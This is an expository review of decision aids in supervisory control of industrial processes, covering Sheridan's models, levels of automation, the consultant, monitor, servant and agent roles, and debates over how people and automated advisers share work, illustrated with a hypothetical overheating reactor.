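# Decision aids in supervisory control: the consultant, monitor, servant and agent roles

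## Supervisory control and the place of a decision aid in the loop

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for the automatic controllers of a machine or industrial process, watches them and steps in when needed. Pilots do this when they fly on autopilot, as do the operators of power stations and chemical plants. A decision aid is a computer system that helps the operator judge the state of the process or choose an action. When Sheridan (1984) described the field in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, the aids in use served people who could take their time, such as doctors making a diagnosis or geologists looking for ore. Engineers were by then planning aids for nuclear power plants and for gas wells at risk of a blowout. Operators there have to consult the aid while the process keeps moving, so how designers connect the aid to the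 process matters a good deal.

### From manual to supervisory control

In manual control the operator works the machine directly. A driver presses the accelerator, glances at the speedometer and eases off. Information passes from the car to the driver, whose actions then change the car's speed. Engineers call this circuit a control loop. The loop runs through the driver's eyes and foot, so nothing regulates the speed if the driver stops watching it.

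Cruise control takes over that one loop. The driver chooses a speed, and a controller compares it with the actual speed and adjusts the throttle. The driver still steers and can still brake. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory report on air defence, uses cruise control as a simple case of automation that assists someone who could do the job by hand. It treats manual and supervisory control as regions of a continuum. A car on cruise control lies near the manual end, and an oil refinery lies much further along. According to *Managing Abnormal Situations II* (1997), most refineries and petrochemical plants use distributed control systems, in which many local controllers each control part of the plant and the operators oversee the whole.

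*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop of nine specialists, defines supervisory control in two ways. Under the strict definition, the computer must close a control loop of its own, sensing, acting and correcting between the operator's adjustments. Under the broad definition, a computer need only stand between the person and the process, condensing data for display or expanding a short command into many detailed movements, even without immediate feedback. The operator may be unable to tell which kind of system is running, because everything passes through the computer in both.

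The idea of supervisory control came out of space flight. Radio signals to a distant spacecraft take minutes or hours, so a controller on the ground who tried to steer by hand would always be reacting to outdated information. According to Hawley and colleagues, Sheridan proposed dividing the intelligence between the spacecraft and the ground, so that equipment on board closes the fast control loop and people on the ground send it goals. The name comes from an analogy with an office, where a supervisor gives general directions and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. Under this arrangement, the person's work becomes intermittent rather than continuous and requires more thinking than hand-eye coordination.

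Supervisory control can be simple. In Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example, a lift operator sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button, which reverses the automatic closing.

### Sheridan's diagrams

Sheridan, an engineer and psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built up the arrangement in a series of block diagrams. The simplest has two boxes, a human operator and a controlled process. The operator sends commands, which Sheridan labels U, to the process and receives measurements, labelled Y, from it. The operator can only estimate the true state of the process, X, and does so from those measurements using a mental model of how the process behaves.

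Sheridan then adds a decision aid as another box, with its own pair of lines to the operator. The operator sends questions, Q, to the aid and gets back answers or advice, A. U and Q both start with the operator and may share a keyboard and screen on a real console, but U changes the process, while Q changes only the information the operator has. The aid may be a computer or another person. Sheridan's example of a human aid is a coach who stands near an athlete and shouts advice.

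The aid can also receive measurements of the process, which Sheridan writes as Y′, and part of the operator's commands, which he writes as U′. Y′ can differ from Y, for example when the aid receives a reading that the operator never sees, or when the operator hears a pump rattle that no sensor reports. If the aid's output conflicts with the operator's judgment, one explanation is that the two are based on different evidence.

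So far this is manual control with advice. Sheridan turns it into supervisory control by putting a computer between the operator and the process, which creates two loops. In the outer loop, the operator exchanges commands and reports with the computer. In the inner loop, which usually runs much faster, the computer exchanges U and Y with the process.

Sheridan next splits this computer into a human-interactive computer, which communicates with the operator in terms that suit people, and a task-interactive computer, which runs the equipment. One human-interactive computer can serve many task-interactive ones, as when a single control station coordinates a dozen automatic subsystems. The link between the two levels may have delays or low bandwidth.

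The decision aid is part of the human-interactive computer, alongside the part that handles commands. Sheridan compares the aid to a research or policy staff, which helps the boss think, and the command part to a production or command staff, which gets things done. Sheridan warns that the two are not cleanly separated in a computer or in an organisation.

*Humanwashing (2026)* objects to how later writers have extended this picture. In Sheridan's drawings of remotely operated machines, sensors and actuators form a real circuit that includes the human. The essay argues that systems that only produce decisions have no such circuit, and it calls the loop a poor metaphor for them. The objection also applies to half of Sheridan's own diagram. U and Y form a control loop, but Q and A carry information that affects the process only if the operator then sends a different U.

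A computer aid, like the operator, needs a model of the process, and the quality of A depends on that model. Sheridan reports an experiment by a student, Frank Laritz, that shows how such a model can fail outside the cases it was built from. Laritz experimented with a network of resistors that could fail in eight ways, wrote down rules linking its inputs and outputs to each failure, and turned the rules into a diagnostic program. The program identified every complete single failure, which was the kind the rules were based on. Given two failures at once, it named one of them in at most 18 of 28 cases, and it identified at most 4 of 8 partial failures. Laritz was the only subject in this part of the work, so the results are weak evidence about aids in general, but they illustrate a problem for any operator who asks for help with a fault the designer never tried.

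### What the supervisor still does

With the inner loop automated, Sheridan's framework leaves the person five functions:

- Plan: learn what the process and its automation can do, and settle on goals, limits and a strategy.
- Teach: turn the plan into instructions for the computer.
- Monitor: watch the automatic operation and make small adjustments.
- Intervene: interrupt it to give new instructions or to take over by hand.
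- Learn: draw on what happened to plan better next time.

These loops run at different speeds. Monitoring repeats at very short intervals. Intervening usually leads back to teaching, because the automation needs a new instruction. Learning leads back to planning, and that loop may take months. Accounts differ slightly in how many functions they list. Sheridan's short later statement, *AUTOMATION*, adds diagnosing problems as a sixth function between monitoring and intervening. This separation is helpful when discussing decision aids, since many of them are designed for diagnosis.

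In *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-risk Industrial Systems*, Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987) count the designer as a decision maker, alongside the operator and the automatic control system. For example, a designer who sets a shutdown temperature decides, years in advance, how hot the plant can get before it shuts down.

Sheridan's five functions have lasted well. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced software developers supervise AI coding agents, programs that plan and carry out programming tasks from a general description. Each developer worked on a task of their own for about 40 minutes, then drew a diagram of how they had supervised the work. The study identified seven functions: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets (saving guidance they keep repeating in a reusable form). The researchers had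 shown the developers Sheridan's framework beforehand, so some of the resemblance may come from having seen it. But the developers were free to depart from it and did so, for example by including waiting, which is not one of Sheridan's functions.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) divides an AI agent's operation into specification, action and inspection, and discusses forms of oversight in which people control the agent before and after it acts instead of during the action. In a control room, by contrast, much of the supervisor's job is watching and interrupting.

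### Situation awareness and a ten-minute problem

*The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction* describes the supervisor as someone who works through "a talented assistant" and must estimate the state of the system before deciding whether the assistant needs help. Success at this is usually called situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening in the process, what it means and what will happen next. Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, formally defined the concept in 1995, and IEEE's *Situational Awareness* traces its study mainly to aviation accidents.

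Supervisors of automated systems still need situation awareness, and automation can make it harder to maintain. A person steering by hand gets constant cues from the machine's response, while a supervisor depends on what the displays provide. Hawley and colleagues identify loss of situation awareness and the decay of unpractised skills as the two main problems that research has found with the supervisor's job.

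In a hypothetical plant, a chemical reactor is at 180 °C and warming by 2 °C a minute. Its relief valve opens at 200 °C, so the operator has ten minutes to notice the rise, diagnose its cause, decide what to do and act.

All four steps draw on the same ten minutes. An operator who first looks at the temperature when it reads 188 °C has used up four of them on noticing, and has six left for everything else. (The sum assumes a steady rise. A reaction that speeds up as it heats would leave less time.)

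The reactor also shows why situation awareness has more than one part. The operator has to know what is happening (the temperature is reading 180 °C and climbing), what it means (whether the reactor is really overheating or the thermometer has drifted), and what comes next (the valve will open in ten minutes). An operator who sees the reading climb can still miss the deadline.

### Three questions and four roles

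Sheridan and Hennessy point out that nobody can follow everything at once in a complex, partly automatic system. They want such a system to present the right information clearly, alert the supervisor to conditions that need attention, and suggest possible actions or set out the likely results of each. One aid need not provide all these services. Aids differ in whether they read live data from the process, whether the operator or the aid starts the exchange, and whether the aid can act on the process.

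A consultant answers the operator's questions but cannot act on the process. A monitor reads live data and reports to the operator without being asked, but it cannot act on the process either. A servant acts on the process only when the operator orders or approves the action. An agent chooses and carries out actions without prior approval.

| Role | Does it read live data? | Who starts the exchange? | Can it act on the process? |
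|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant | It may | The operator | No |
| Monitor | Yes | The aid | No |
| Servant | Usually | The operator with an order, or the aid with a proposal | Only on the operator's order or approval |
| Agent | In practice, yes | The aid | Yes, without prior approval |

On Sheridan's diagram, the consultant occupies the box marked "decision aid", taking in Q and returning A. A monitor sends A without waiting for Q. Servants and agents also act on the command side, so calling them decision aids broadens the term beyond Sheridan's glossary, which defines a decision aid as something that provides useful information to an operator. The broader use is still worthwhile because some systems combine advice and action, and an operator needs to know which to expect.

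*Operator Role Definition and Human System Integration* (Knee and Schryver, 1989) describes one such combination, Mitchell's design for an "operator's associate". It offers timely advice and reminders, as a monitor does, and takes over parts of the control task at the operator's request, as a servant does. Nuclear power plants provide an old example of an agent. Sheridan and Hennessy describe safeguards that insert control rods or inject coolant without prior approval when electronics detect an extreme abnormality. The operators take the follow-up steps and deal with milder failures themselves.

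Other schemes divide the range differently, and the best known has ten levels of automation. The University of Auckland's *PSYCHOLOGY*, a set of undated lecture notes on real-time control, has three models, in which the computer is a slave, a consultant or an overlord. None of the three obviously fits a machine that only monitors and warns.

### Advisory and on-line

An on-line aid receives live data from the process. It can also be advisory, meaning that it cannot act on the process, so "on-line" does not imply "in control".

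A decision aid can also be advisory without being on-line. Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, describes a typical session with a "computer consultant". The user starts the session, enters the data the machine prompts for, and then accepts or overrides the solution it offers. The program has no sensors, so the user has to gather the data, and the user also carries out the advice. An operator with ten minutes available would spend some of that time entering data.

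Chevron's Operator Advisor System, or OPAS, removed that chore and left the rest of the operator's job unchanged. *EXPERT SYSTEM TRAINS, ADVISES PROCESS OPERATORS* (Touchstone, Blackwell and colleagues, 1990) describes a prototype at the company's refinery in Richmond, California, that ran on a personal computer linked to the plant's monitoring computer. OPAS took a snapshot of the relevant measurements and turned each into a word such as "High", "Ok" or "Low". It combined the words into a pattern and searched a store of experienced operators' advice for a match. For example, four readings from a unit that burns carbon off a catalyst (oxygen, carbon dioxide, remaining carbon and temperature) might give "Lo, Ok, Ok, Hi". If OPAS found no match, it said so on the screen, and the operator could add advice for next time.

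OPAS displayed its advice only on request and left the decision to the operator, so by the three questions it is an on-line consultant. Its designers chose that role partly because they believed that people take advice best when they have asked for it, and partly because the software was too slow to check the whole plant in the background. It could check only the section that the operator had on the screen. Touchstone and colleagues contrast OPAS with "sentry" systems, which are monitors because they detect faults and raise alarms by themselves. By their account, sentry systems took far more computing power and labour to build. The article appeared before OPAS formally entered service and gives no operating results, so it shows that an on-line consultant was feasible in 1990 but not how much good it did.

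In some parts of a plant, the equipment allows only an advisory aid, because the operator has to make the adjustments however good the data feed is. Ayral, Stahl and Glidewell (1998), in *Expert systems aid plant operation managers*, recommend expert systems for variables that no automatic loop controls, such as louvre settings, bypass openings and fan switching.

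## The main classifications and how they fit together

Researchers have been sorting automation into levels since the late 1950s, and *A literature review on the levels of automation during the years* compares the schemes they have proposed. The names consultant, monitor, servant and agent come from several literatures, and their meanings sometimes differ from one to another. The best-known schemes do not list the four together.

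Expert-system builders of the 1980s used "consultant" for a program that gives advice. Knee and Schryver apply the word to either party, so a person can be a consultant to a machine. "Monitor" is a step on the scale of authority for military systems that Miller (2005) proposed in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*. "Servant" is close to the "slave" of the Auckland lecture notes and to Mitchell's operator's associate, which is always subordinate to the operator. "Agent" has the least settled meaning of the four. Work on human-machine cooperation often uses it for people, such as air traffic controllers, as well as computers.

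The schemes also use different criteria. Some classify aids by how much the computer may do without permission, others by which part of the job it does, and one by who is responsible for the result. The same aid can therefore fall in the middle of one scheme and at the end of another without being misclassified in either.

### The ten levels

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank were studying the remote control of underwater robots. As Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, tell the story, the two knew that nobody could yet build a fully autonomous machine for such demanding work. Levels of automation were a way to get some of the benefits of autonomy without one. Most readers know the levels from a condensed list, which runs roughly like this:

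1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts, and tells the person only if asked.
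9. The computer acts, and decides for itself whether to tell the person.
10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

Miller points out that this list describes a relationship of authority but gives little idea of what either party is doing. The most important boundary for an operator is between levels 5 and 6. In the overheating reactor example, the screen at level 2 lists everything the operator could do, such as increasing the cooling, cutting the feed or shutting down. At level 4 it shows only "increase the cooling". At level 5 the operator can approve that line with a button, and the computer then opens the cooling valve. At level 6 the computer starts a countdown of, say, two minutes and opens the valve unless the operator objects. If the operator has left the room, the reactor gets extra cooling at level 6 but not at level 5.

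Level 5 is an example of management by consent, in which the computer acts only after the operator approves. Level 6 is management by exception, in which it acts unless the operator stops it.

The condensed list leaves out much of the 1978 table, which ran to three pages and had separate columns for the person's functions and the computer's, with arrows between them. The table broke each exchange into requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the person about it. Its title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Running a plant takes many such steps, so the levels don't apply to a plant as a whole. Johnson and colleagues quote Sheridan's later remark that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

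### Fewer levels, more dimensions

Mica Endsley and her co-author Kiris reduced the range to five levels in 1995. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, summarises them. With no automation, the person decides and acts alone. With "decision support", the system makes suggestions but the person still decides and acts. Under "consensual AI" the system decides and acts, provided the person concurs. Under "monitored AI" it decides and acts unless the person vetoes it, and under full automation the person does nothing. (In "monitored AI" the person does the monitoring, so the label has nothing to do with an aid that watches and warns.)

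This shorter scheme keeps the boundary between consent and veto. It drops the number of options offered, which separated levels 2, 3 and 4, and the rules about reporting afterwards, which separated levels 7 to 10.

An older scheme is more useful for placing a monitor. In 1987 Wiener, writing about aviation, described automation along two axes, how much the computer monitors and how much it controls. A warning system in a hand-flown aircraft is high on monitoring and low on controlling, and a simple autopilot with no fault detection is the reverse. It is hard to rank these two aircraft on a single scale of automation.

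Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, went further in this direction. They wanted to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. Their model has four stages of automation:

- acquiring information
- analysing it
- selecting a decision or action
- carrying the action out

Each stage can have its own level of automation, from low to high. In the reactor, the stages are reading the thermometers, working out that the relief valve will open in ten minutes, choosing to increase the cooling, and opening the cooling valve. A designer might automate the first two almost completely and leave the others to the operator. Another might have the operator diagnose the fault and choose the remedy, and let the computer work the valves. Both plants are "partly automated", but an operator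 moving from one to the other would have to learn a different job.

Four separate levels are awkward to compare, however, so researchers often combine them into a "degree of automation", in which both a higher level and a later stage count as more automation. This brings back a single ranking and some of the problems that the four stages were meant to solve.

Miller accepts the stages but regards them as a coarse grouping of tasks, which a designer could divide much more finely. He also adds a third dimension, the resources the computer may use. His example is subordinates who book travel, whose autonomy can differ in two ways that the ten levels don't capture. A subordinate who can act on a request to be in Los Angeles on Monday has more autonomy than one who must be told which website to use, and one who can spend $5,000 has more than one who must ask about anything over $100.

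Miller divides authority itself into seven steps. At the first, the subordinate has full authority and need not report. At the second, the subordinate must inform the supervisor. At the next three, the supervisor can override the subordinate, must approve the plan, or merely receives a recommendation. The sixth step is "monitor", in which the person starts planning and acting, and the automation follows along and offers criticism or improvements. The seventh is no delegation. Miller's monitor differs from an alarm system because it responds to what the operator is doing, whereas an alarm gives information about the process.

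Miller also lets authority vary from one task to the next. In one example, an unmanned aircraft is sent to photograph a target. The automation might need approval to take off, have full authority over the flight to the target, and only make recommendations about the photograph. Under the definitions of the four roles, this system is a servant during take-off, an agent in flight and a consultant over the target. A role describes a computer's part in a particular task, so a single machine may have several roles.

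### Whether the aid can act, and where it is connected

Patrick Millot, who works on human-machine systems in France, classifies decision aids by whether they can act on the process. *Towards a Multi-sector cooperation in Air-Traffic Control supported by a Meta-Common Workspace*, by Guiost, Debernard and colleagues, describes the distinction. In vertical cooperation, only the operator can act, and the aid gives advice based on the same information about the process that the operator has. In horizontal cooperation, both can act, so they are at the same level of the hierarchy, and they divide the tasks between them to keep the operator's workload under control.

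Despite the name, an aid in horizontal cooperation need not be the operator's equal. In the air traffic system that Guiost and colleagues describe, human controllers define each conflict between aircraft and choose a strategy for resolving it. A program called STAR then works out a solution that follows the strategy, and if the controller decides to delegate the task, STAR sends the instructions to the aircraft. The cooperation is horizontal because STAR can act, but it acts only when a controller delegates the task to it. Millot's division separates advice from action but does not take into account whether the aid needs permission to act.

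Guiost and colleagues add a second classification, from Schmidt, based on how the parties combine their efforts. The parties may divide a task that is too large for one of them, compare separate answers to the same problem, or contribute different skills. Any of these could occur with a servant or an agent. A consultant most naturally fits the comparison of answers, with the operator checking the aid's answer against their own.

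Control engineers have been more interested in where an expert system connects to the automatic controller. Verbruggen and Åström (1989), in *Artificial Intelligence and Feedback Control*, distinguish indirect from direct expert control. In indirect control, ordinary algorithms run the process and the expert system supervises them. It may adjust their settings or switch between them as conditions change. In direct control, the expert system replaces the controller and computes the control signal itself. On Sheridan's diagram, a direct expert controller sits inside the fast inner loop, and an indirect one sits above it, doing some of the teaching and adjusting that the human supervisor would otherwise do.

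Speed determines the role of a direct expert controller. EXPERT-3, built at Delft University of Technology, arranged its rules in layers, each refining the conclusion of the one before. When it had to act, it used the best conclusion it had reached so far. Its shortest possible cycle was 55 milliseconds, and its more accurate control took 430 milliseconds. No operator can approve an action every half second, so EXPERT-3 had to be an agent.

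An indirect expert control system can have different roles. An automatic tuner that runs when an engineer starts it is a servant. A supervisor that keeps retuning the controllers by itself is an agent, even though it does not operate the valves directly. The same system may also be a consultant, since Verbruggen and Åström describe an expert control system that could respond to requests such as one for a list of the ten worst-performing control loops.

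### Giving the person a role

Most of these schemes describe the computer's role, and the reader has to infer the person's. Knee and Schryver assign the person and the computer roles from the same list. Their grid, which comes from earlier work by Schryver, combines three degrees of responsibility (none, joint and full) with three degrees of control to give nine roles. Two partners who together hold all the responsibility and all the control occupy opposite positions on the grid.

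An operator with full responsibility and full control is a "sole participant", and a partner with neither is a "consultant". The familiar example is an operator with an advisory aid. The roles can also be reversed, so that a fully automated controller is the sole participant and the human is a consultant, suggesting control strategies that the machine can ignore. Knee and Schryver expect such a person to have trouble staying alert and keeping an accurate picture of the process, and to find little in the job to care about.

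Knee and Schryver describe an extreme case of supervisory control in which a "supervisor" has full responsibility and no control, while an "assistant" has full control and no responsibility. Confusingly, their diagram also labels the supervisor's corner "monitor", so a monitor in this sense is the one in charge, and is usually human.

Several partnerships lie between these extremes. In one, a senior partner keeps all the responsibility but shares control with a junior partner, as a master does with an apprentice. In another, both partners share responsibility but only one has control. They have to agree on each intended action, which makes explanation important. This arrangement is unstable, so the partners may not keep the roles a designer assigns them. If the partner in control becomes too dominant, the other becomes a consultant. If the partner in control is too passive about the shared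 responsibility, or explains things badly, the pair reverts to supervisor and assistant.

Even equal partners come in four kinds, because they can share responsibility and control or divide them up:

- Associates share both. They do the same tasks, back each other up and negotiate before either tries something new.
- Cooperators share responsibility but have separate controls.
- Symbionts have separate responsibilities and separate controls, and ask permission when one's plans affect the other's area.
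- Competitors have separate responsibilities but the same controls, so one may undo what the other needs.

In the last case, for example, a computer responsible for energy use and an operator responsible for product quality might both adjust the same heater in a plant. The ten levels don't cover this conflict, because the computer and the operator are each acting within their own authority.

### Placing the four roles

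The table gives the nearest position for each role. Several cells are approximate.

| Scheme | Consultant | Monitor | Servant | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten levels (1978) | 2 to 4 | None of its own; 2 to 4 if it suggests actions | 5, if the aid proposes the action | 6 to 10 |
| Monitoring and controlling axes (1987) | Low on both | High monitoring, low controlling | Some controlling | Some or much controlling |
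| Five levels (1995) | Decision support | Decision support, if it suggests actions | Consensual AI | Monitored AI or full automation |
| Four stages (2000) | Analysis, and often suggested actions | Acquisition and analysis | Carrying out, with the operator's approval | Selection and carrying out |
| Seven steps of authority (2005) | Recommend | Monitor, in part | Approval | Override, inform or full |
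| Vertical and horizontal cooperation | Vertical | Vertical | Horizontal | Horizontal |
| Indirect and direct expert control (1989) | Indirect, when it answers queries | No separate place | Indirect, when a person starts it | Indirect or direct |
| Responsibility and control grid (1989) | Consultant | Same position as consultant | Assistant or junior partner | Assistant, partner or sole participant |

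The monitor role fits the ten levels worst. A monitor gives advice without being asked, whereas a consultant gives it on request, and the levels do not record whether advice was requested. For example, two aids might both recommend more cooling for the reactor, the monitor when the temperature reaches 182 °C and the consultant when the operator happens to ask at 188 °C. Both aids are at level 4, but if the temperature is rising at 2 °C a minute, the operator with the monitor has nine minutes left before the relief valve opens and the operator with the consultant has six.

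The original 1978 table showed who starts the exchange, but the roles never varied. Johnson and colleagues observe that only the person could request options and only the computer could do the telling. The table assumed a supervisor who starts the activity and watches over it. The levels do distinguish who speaks first after the computer has acted. At level 7 it reports unasked, at level 8 it reports only if asked, and at level 9 it chooses whether to report. A similar distinction among levels 2 to 4 would have separated monitors from consultants.

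A monitor that only warns is also hard to assign a level. A reactor overheating alarm offers no options, so it falls short of level 2, but level 1 is for computers that give no help at all. The four stages fit such a monitor better because they count detecting and analysing a problem as tasks in themselves. They still do not distinguish a monitor from an on-line consultant such as Chevron's OPAS, which did the same work but showed the result only on request. Of the schemes in the table, Wiener's axes separate the two most clearly.

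Servants are awkward to classify for a different reason. At level 5, the computer makes a suggestion and the person approves it. A servant may also carry out an order that the operator thought of unaided, and the condensed list has no level for that. Agents range from level 6 to level 10, and one that allows two minutes for a veto leaves the operator much more influence than one that never reports what it has done.

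The responsibility grid fits loosely because it does not cover whether an assistant needs prior approval. An assistant with full control might wait for orders or act alone, and Knee and Schryver's definition covers both. An agent's place in the grid depends on whether the people who install it think a machine can take any responsibility.

In *A Taxonomy of Level of Automation in Intelligent Operational Supervisory Task*, Wang, Guo and colleagues find the traditional levels of automation hard to apply directly when dividing up supervisory work, and they propose a taxonomy for that purpose. Other researchers doubt that a better list of levels would help.

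### The dispute over levels

The main conceptual objection to levels is that they don't show how the person and the machine depend on each other. Johnson and colleagues begin with the word "autonomy", which can mean doing a job without help or being free from outside control. A computer that can find options, choose one and carry it out unaided is fully autonomous in the first sense, but has no autonomy in the second if it may do so only at a person's direction. It might be rated somewhere in the middle of the ten levels, which would show neither its full ability nor its lack of independence.

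They also deny that the levels form a proper order. A computer that only lists options still has a great deal of power over the choice if it filters the list and the operator has no other way of finding out what is possible. In the reactor example, a level 3 aid that leaves "shut down" off its short list may affect the outcome more than a level 5 aid whose single proposal the operator can easily reject.

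Autonomy also depends on the size of the task, and almost any machine can be described as fully autonomous if the task is small enough. The cars in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a US government competition for driverless vehicles, were fully autonomous on the competition course but could not have done an everyday errand such as buying groceries. Some entrants could follow a road but not cope with traffic. One could call such a car semi-autonomous, or redefine the task as following an empty road and call it fully autonomous.

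This argument is sound, but part of it is an objection to how later writers used the levels. Sheridan and Verplank confined their table to a single step, as Johnson and colleagues note. The point about order is harder to answer because it applies to a single step too.

The alternative they propose, "coactive design", starts from interdependence. The designer lists what the person and the computer each do, and then what each needs from the other to do it. To approve a proposal, for example, the person needs to know the reasons for it and how confident the computer is. The computer needs the approval and any limits on what it may do. In the reactor, the operator might know that another unit needs the same cooling water, and so limit how much the computer may use. A designer working from a level 5 label would provide an approval button. With the longer analysis, the designer would also provide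 a place for the computer's reasons and a way for the operator to enter the limit on cooling water.

Some of this dependence is optional. A team member can finish a job without telling anyone it is running late, but the others will work better if they know. Johnson and colleagues call this soft interdependence. From their own observations, they believe it separates great teams from good ones, and they note that research has paid little attention to it.

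Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to a different assumption, that more automation must mean less human control. He puts the two on separate axes and urges designers to aim for high levels of both. Cruise control is a modest example, since the driver can cancel it by braking. On the ten-level scale, each step up takes some control away from the person, so no level combines high automation with high human control.

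Kaber, a longtime researcher on levels of automation, defends them on practical grounds. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning report his arguments that levels are convenient and that designers should not abandon them until researchers offer something better. Kaber wants more detailed descriptions of how people respond at each level. He also cites the adoption of levels of driving automation by SAE, an engineering standards body, as evidence that practitioners find levels useful.

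Jamieson and Skraaning reject both reasons. They argue that a model that predicts poorly is not useful, especially in safety-critical design, and that a theory can be wrong before anyone has found a replacement. Their first argument rests on experiments about whether levels predict performance, which is a separate question from whether they describe a system well.

Their examples from industry are more relevant to description. According to a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, several airlines began with policies that defined strict levels of cockpit automation. However, pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in many combinations that cannot be ranked in a single order. Several of the airlines dropped the levels and told pilots to use whatever combination suited the situation. In oil drilling, a technical group had spent five or six meetings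 on the levels when its speaker asked a 2014 workshop whether anyone found them useful. Nobody in the audience, which was made up of people trying to automate drilling, said yes, though this was only one workshop.

Jamieson and Skraaning also note that the SAE scheme excludes automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both affect the car's speed or direction. This makes the scheme tidier but less helpful to someone who wants to know everything that might act on the brakes.

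Other defenders of levels have conceded some points. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that simplifying parts of the model and elaborating others can address some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, also summarises other researchers' views. Endsley still finds levels useful but wants a broader model that includes interface design. Cummings sees no use for them beyond classification. Naikar objects that they record who does each task, whereas a designer may need to know who could do it if circumstances changed.

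Kaber responds by assigning each method to a different stage of a project. Designers use levels at the start, when they are considering which divisions of work are feasible. They use coactive design at the detailed stage and through prototype testing. This is a sensible compromise, though it gives the critics much of what they wanted. A designer who follows Kaber's plan can begin by setting the reactor's computer at level 5, but will still have to work out what the operator needs to see before pressing the button.

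## The consultant: advice when the operator asks

Consulting a decision aid takes six steps. The operator notices a problem, frames a question, supplies data, receives an answer, judges it and acts. The aid provides the answer and, if it is on-line, perhaps some of the data. The operator does the rest, so an aid that gives excellent answers can still leave the operator worse off if the other steps go badly.

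### One consultation, step by step

Suppose the operator of the overheating reactor has a consultant with no connection to the plant. As before, the reactor is at 180 °C and warming by 2 °C a minute, and its relief valve opens at 200 °C. The times in the table are invented for illustration.

| Step | Time taken | Temperature at the end | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the rise | 1 minute | 182 °C | The operator is busy with something else |
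| Frame a question | 30 seconds | 183 °C | The question is about a symptom, not the cause |
| Supply data | 2 minutes | 187 °C | The operator mistypes a reading or leaves one out |
| Receive an answer | 30 seconds | 188 °C | The designer never considered this fault |
| Judge the answer | 2 minutes | 192 °C | The operator accepts a bad answer or rejects a good one |
| Act | 1 minute | 194 °C | The operator adjusts the wrong valve |

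The consultation itself, from framing the question to judging the answer, takes five of the ten minutes. The operator finishes with three minutes left for the extra cooling to take effect. An operator who first notices the rise at 188 °C and works at the same speed finishes just as the relief valve opens.

An on-line consultant would save the two minutes of typing, and its answer would be more up to date. In the example, the operator might type in a temperature of 183 °C and get advice when the reactor has already reached 188 °C. But a live connection doesn't help much if the program is slow. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Use of computers to enhance nuclear power plant diagnosis and operator response* (1998), a report on a specialists' meeting, warns that expert systems can slow down as the knowledge needed for a decision grows. The slowdown became obvious when the systems ran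 on-line, where a diagnosis has to arrive before the state of the plant has changed.

A less obvious problem is that the operator may ask the wrong question. An operator who asks how to bring the temperature down may get sound advice about cooling water when the real fault is a feed valve stuck open. Woods cites studies by Alty and Coombs of advisers who helped people use a university's computers. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser asked for specific facts, then offered a solution with little explanation. The solution usually worked, but it often solved a problem similar to the user's real one. In the more successful sessions, an experienced user and a specialist shared control of the conversation and worked out together what the problem was.

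Rejecting an answer also takes time. The operator in the example finishes judging the answer at 192 °C, with four minutes left. If the answer looks wrong and acting still takes a minute, three minutes remain for a fresh diagnosis. The operator would have had eight minutes without asking the consultant.

### Woods's objection to the machine expert

In a 1985 article, Woods argues against building consultants as stand-alone experts. Engineers who take that approach concentrate on building a program that usually gives correct solutions, and leave the user's part until later. The user has to enter the data and carry out the advice, and so becomes an interface between the machine and its surroundings. The machine controls the conversation, and the user has to filter out its bad answers.

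When users reject a machine's solutions, its designers tend to think the users need persuading. Woods quotes a proposal for a medical system that would let doctors enter the facts they considered important even if the program did not use them. In Woods's view, reluctance to accept a machine's solutions is very often a symptom of a badly designed partnership. Letting doctors enter unused facts would not fix the design.

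Filtering the machine's advice is difficult because, in practice, the user can only accept or reject it but remains responsible for the outcome. Woods calls this a double bind. Some users may reject all the advice, perhaps finding grounds to call the machine unreliable. Others may never override the machine, because the consequences of being wrong after an override are too serious. People who refer a problem to a human specialist usually avoid this bind, since they hand over both authority and responsibility.

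The machine's answer may also be unclear. Many diagnostic programs list several possibilities with a confidence figure for each, and Woods points out that these figures often support only a ranking, although they look more precise on the display. An operator who reads "pump fault 0.6, sensor drift 0.3" might conclude that a pump fault is twice as likely, when the figures show only that it is more likely. Even if the likelihoods are accurate, a less likely fault may deserve attention first because its consequences are much worse.

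Woods suggests describing the filter with signal detection theory, which uses two quantities. Sensitivity is how well the person can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The response criterion is how much evidence the person needs before accepting or rejecting an answer, given the costs and benefits of each outcome. Both affect whether the person improves on the machine.

For example, suppose that a consultant is right in 90 of 100 consultations. Its operator rejects 5 of the 10 wrong answers, but also 9 of the 90 right ones. The operator then acts on 81 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and has 14 problems to solve unaided. If the operator solves fewer than 9 of those 14, the pair gets fewer than 90 right and does worse than the consultant alone. An operator who rejected answers more readily would catch more mistakes but also reject more good advice.

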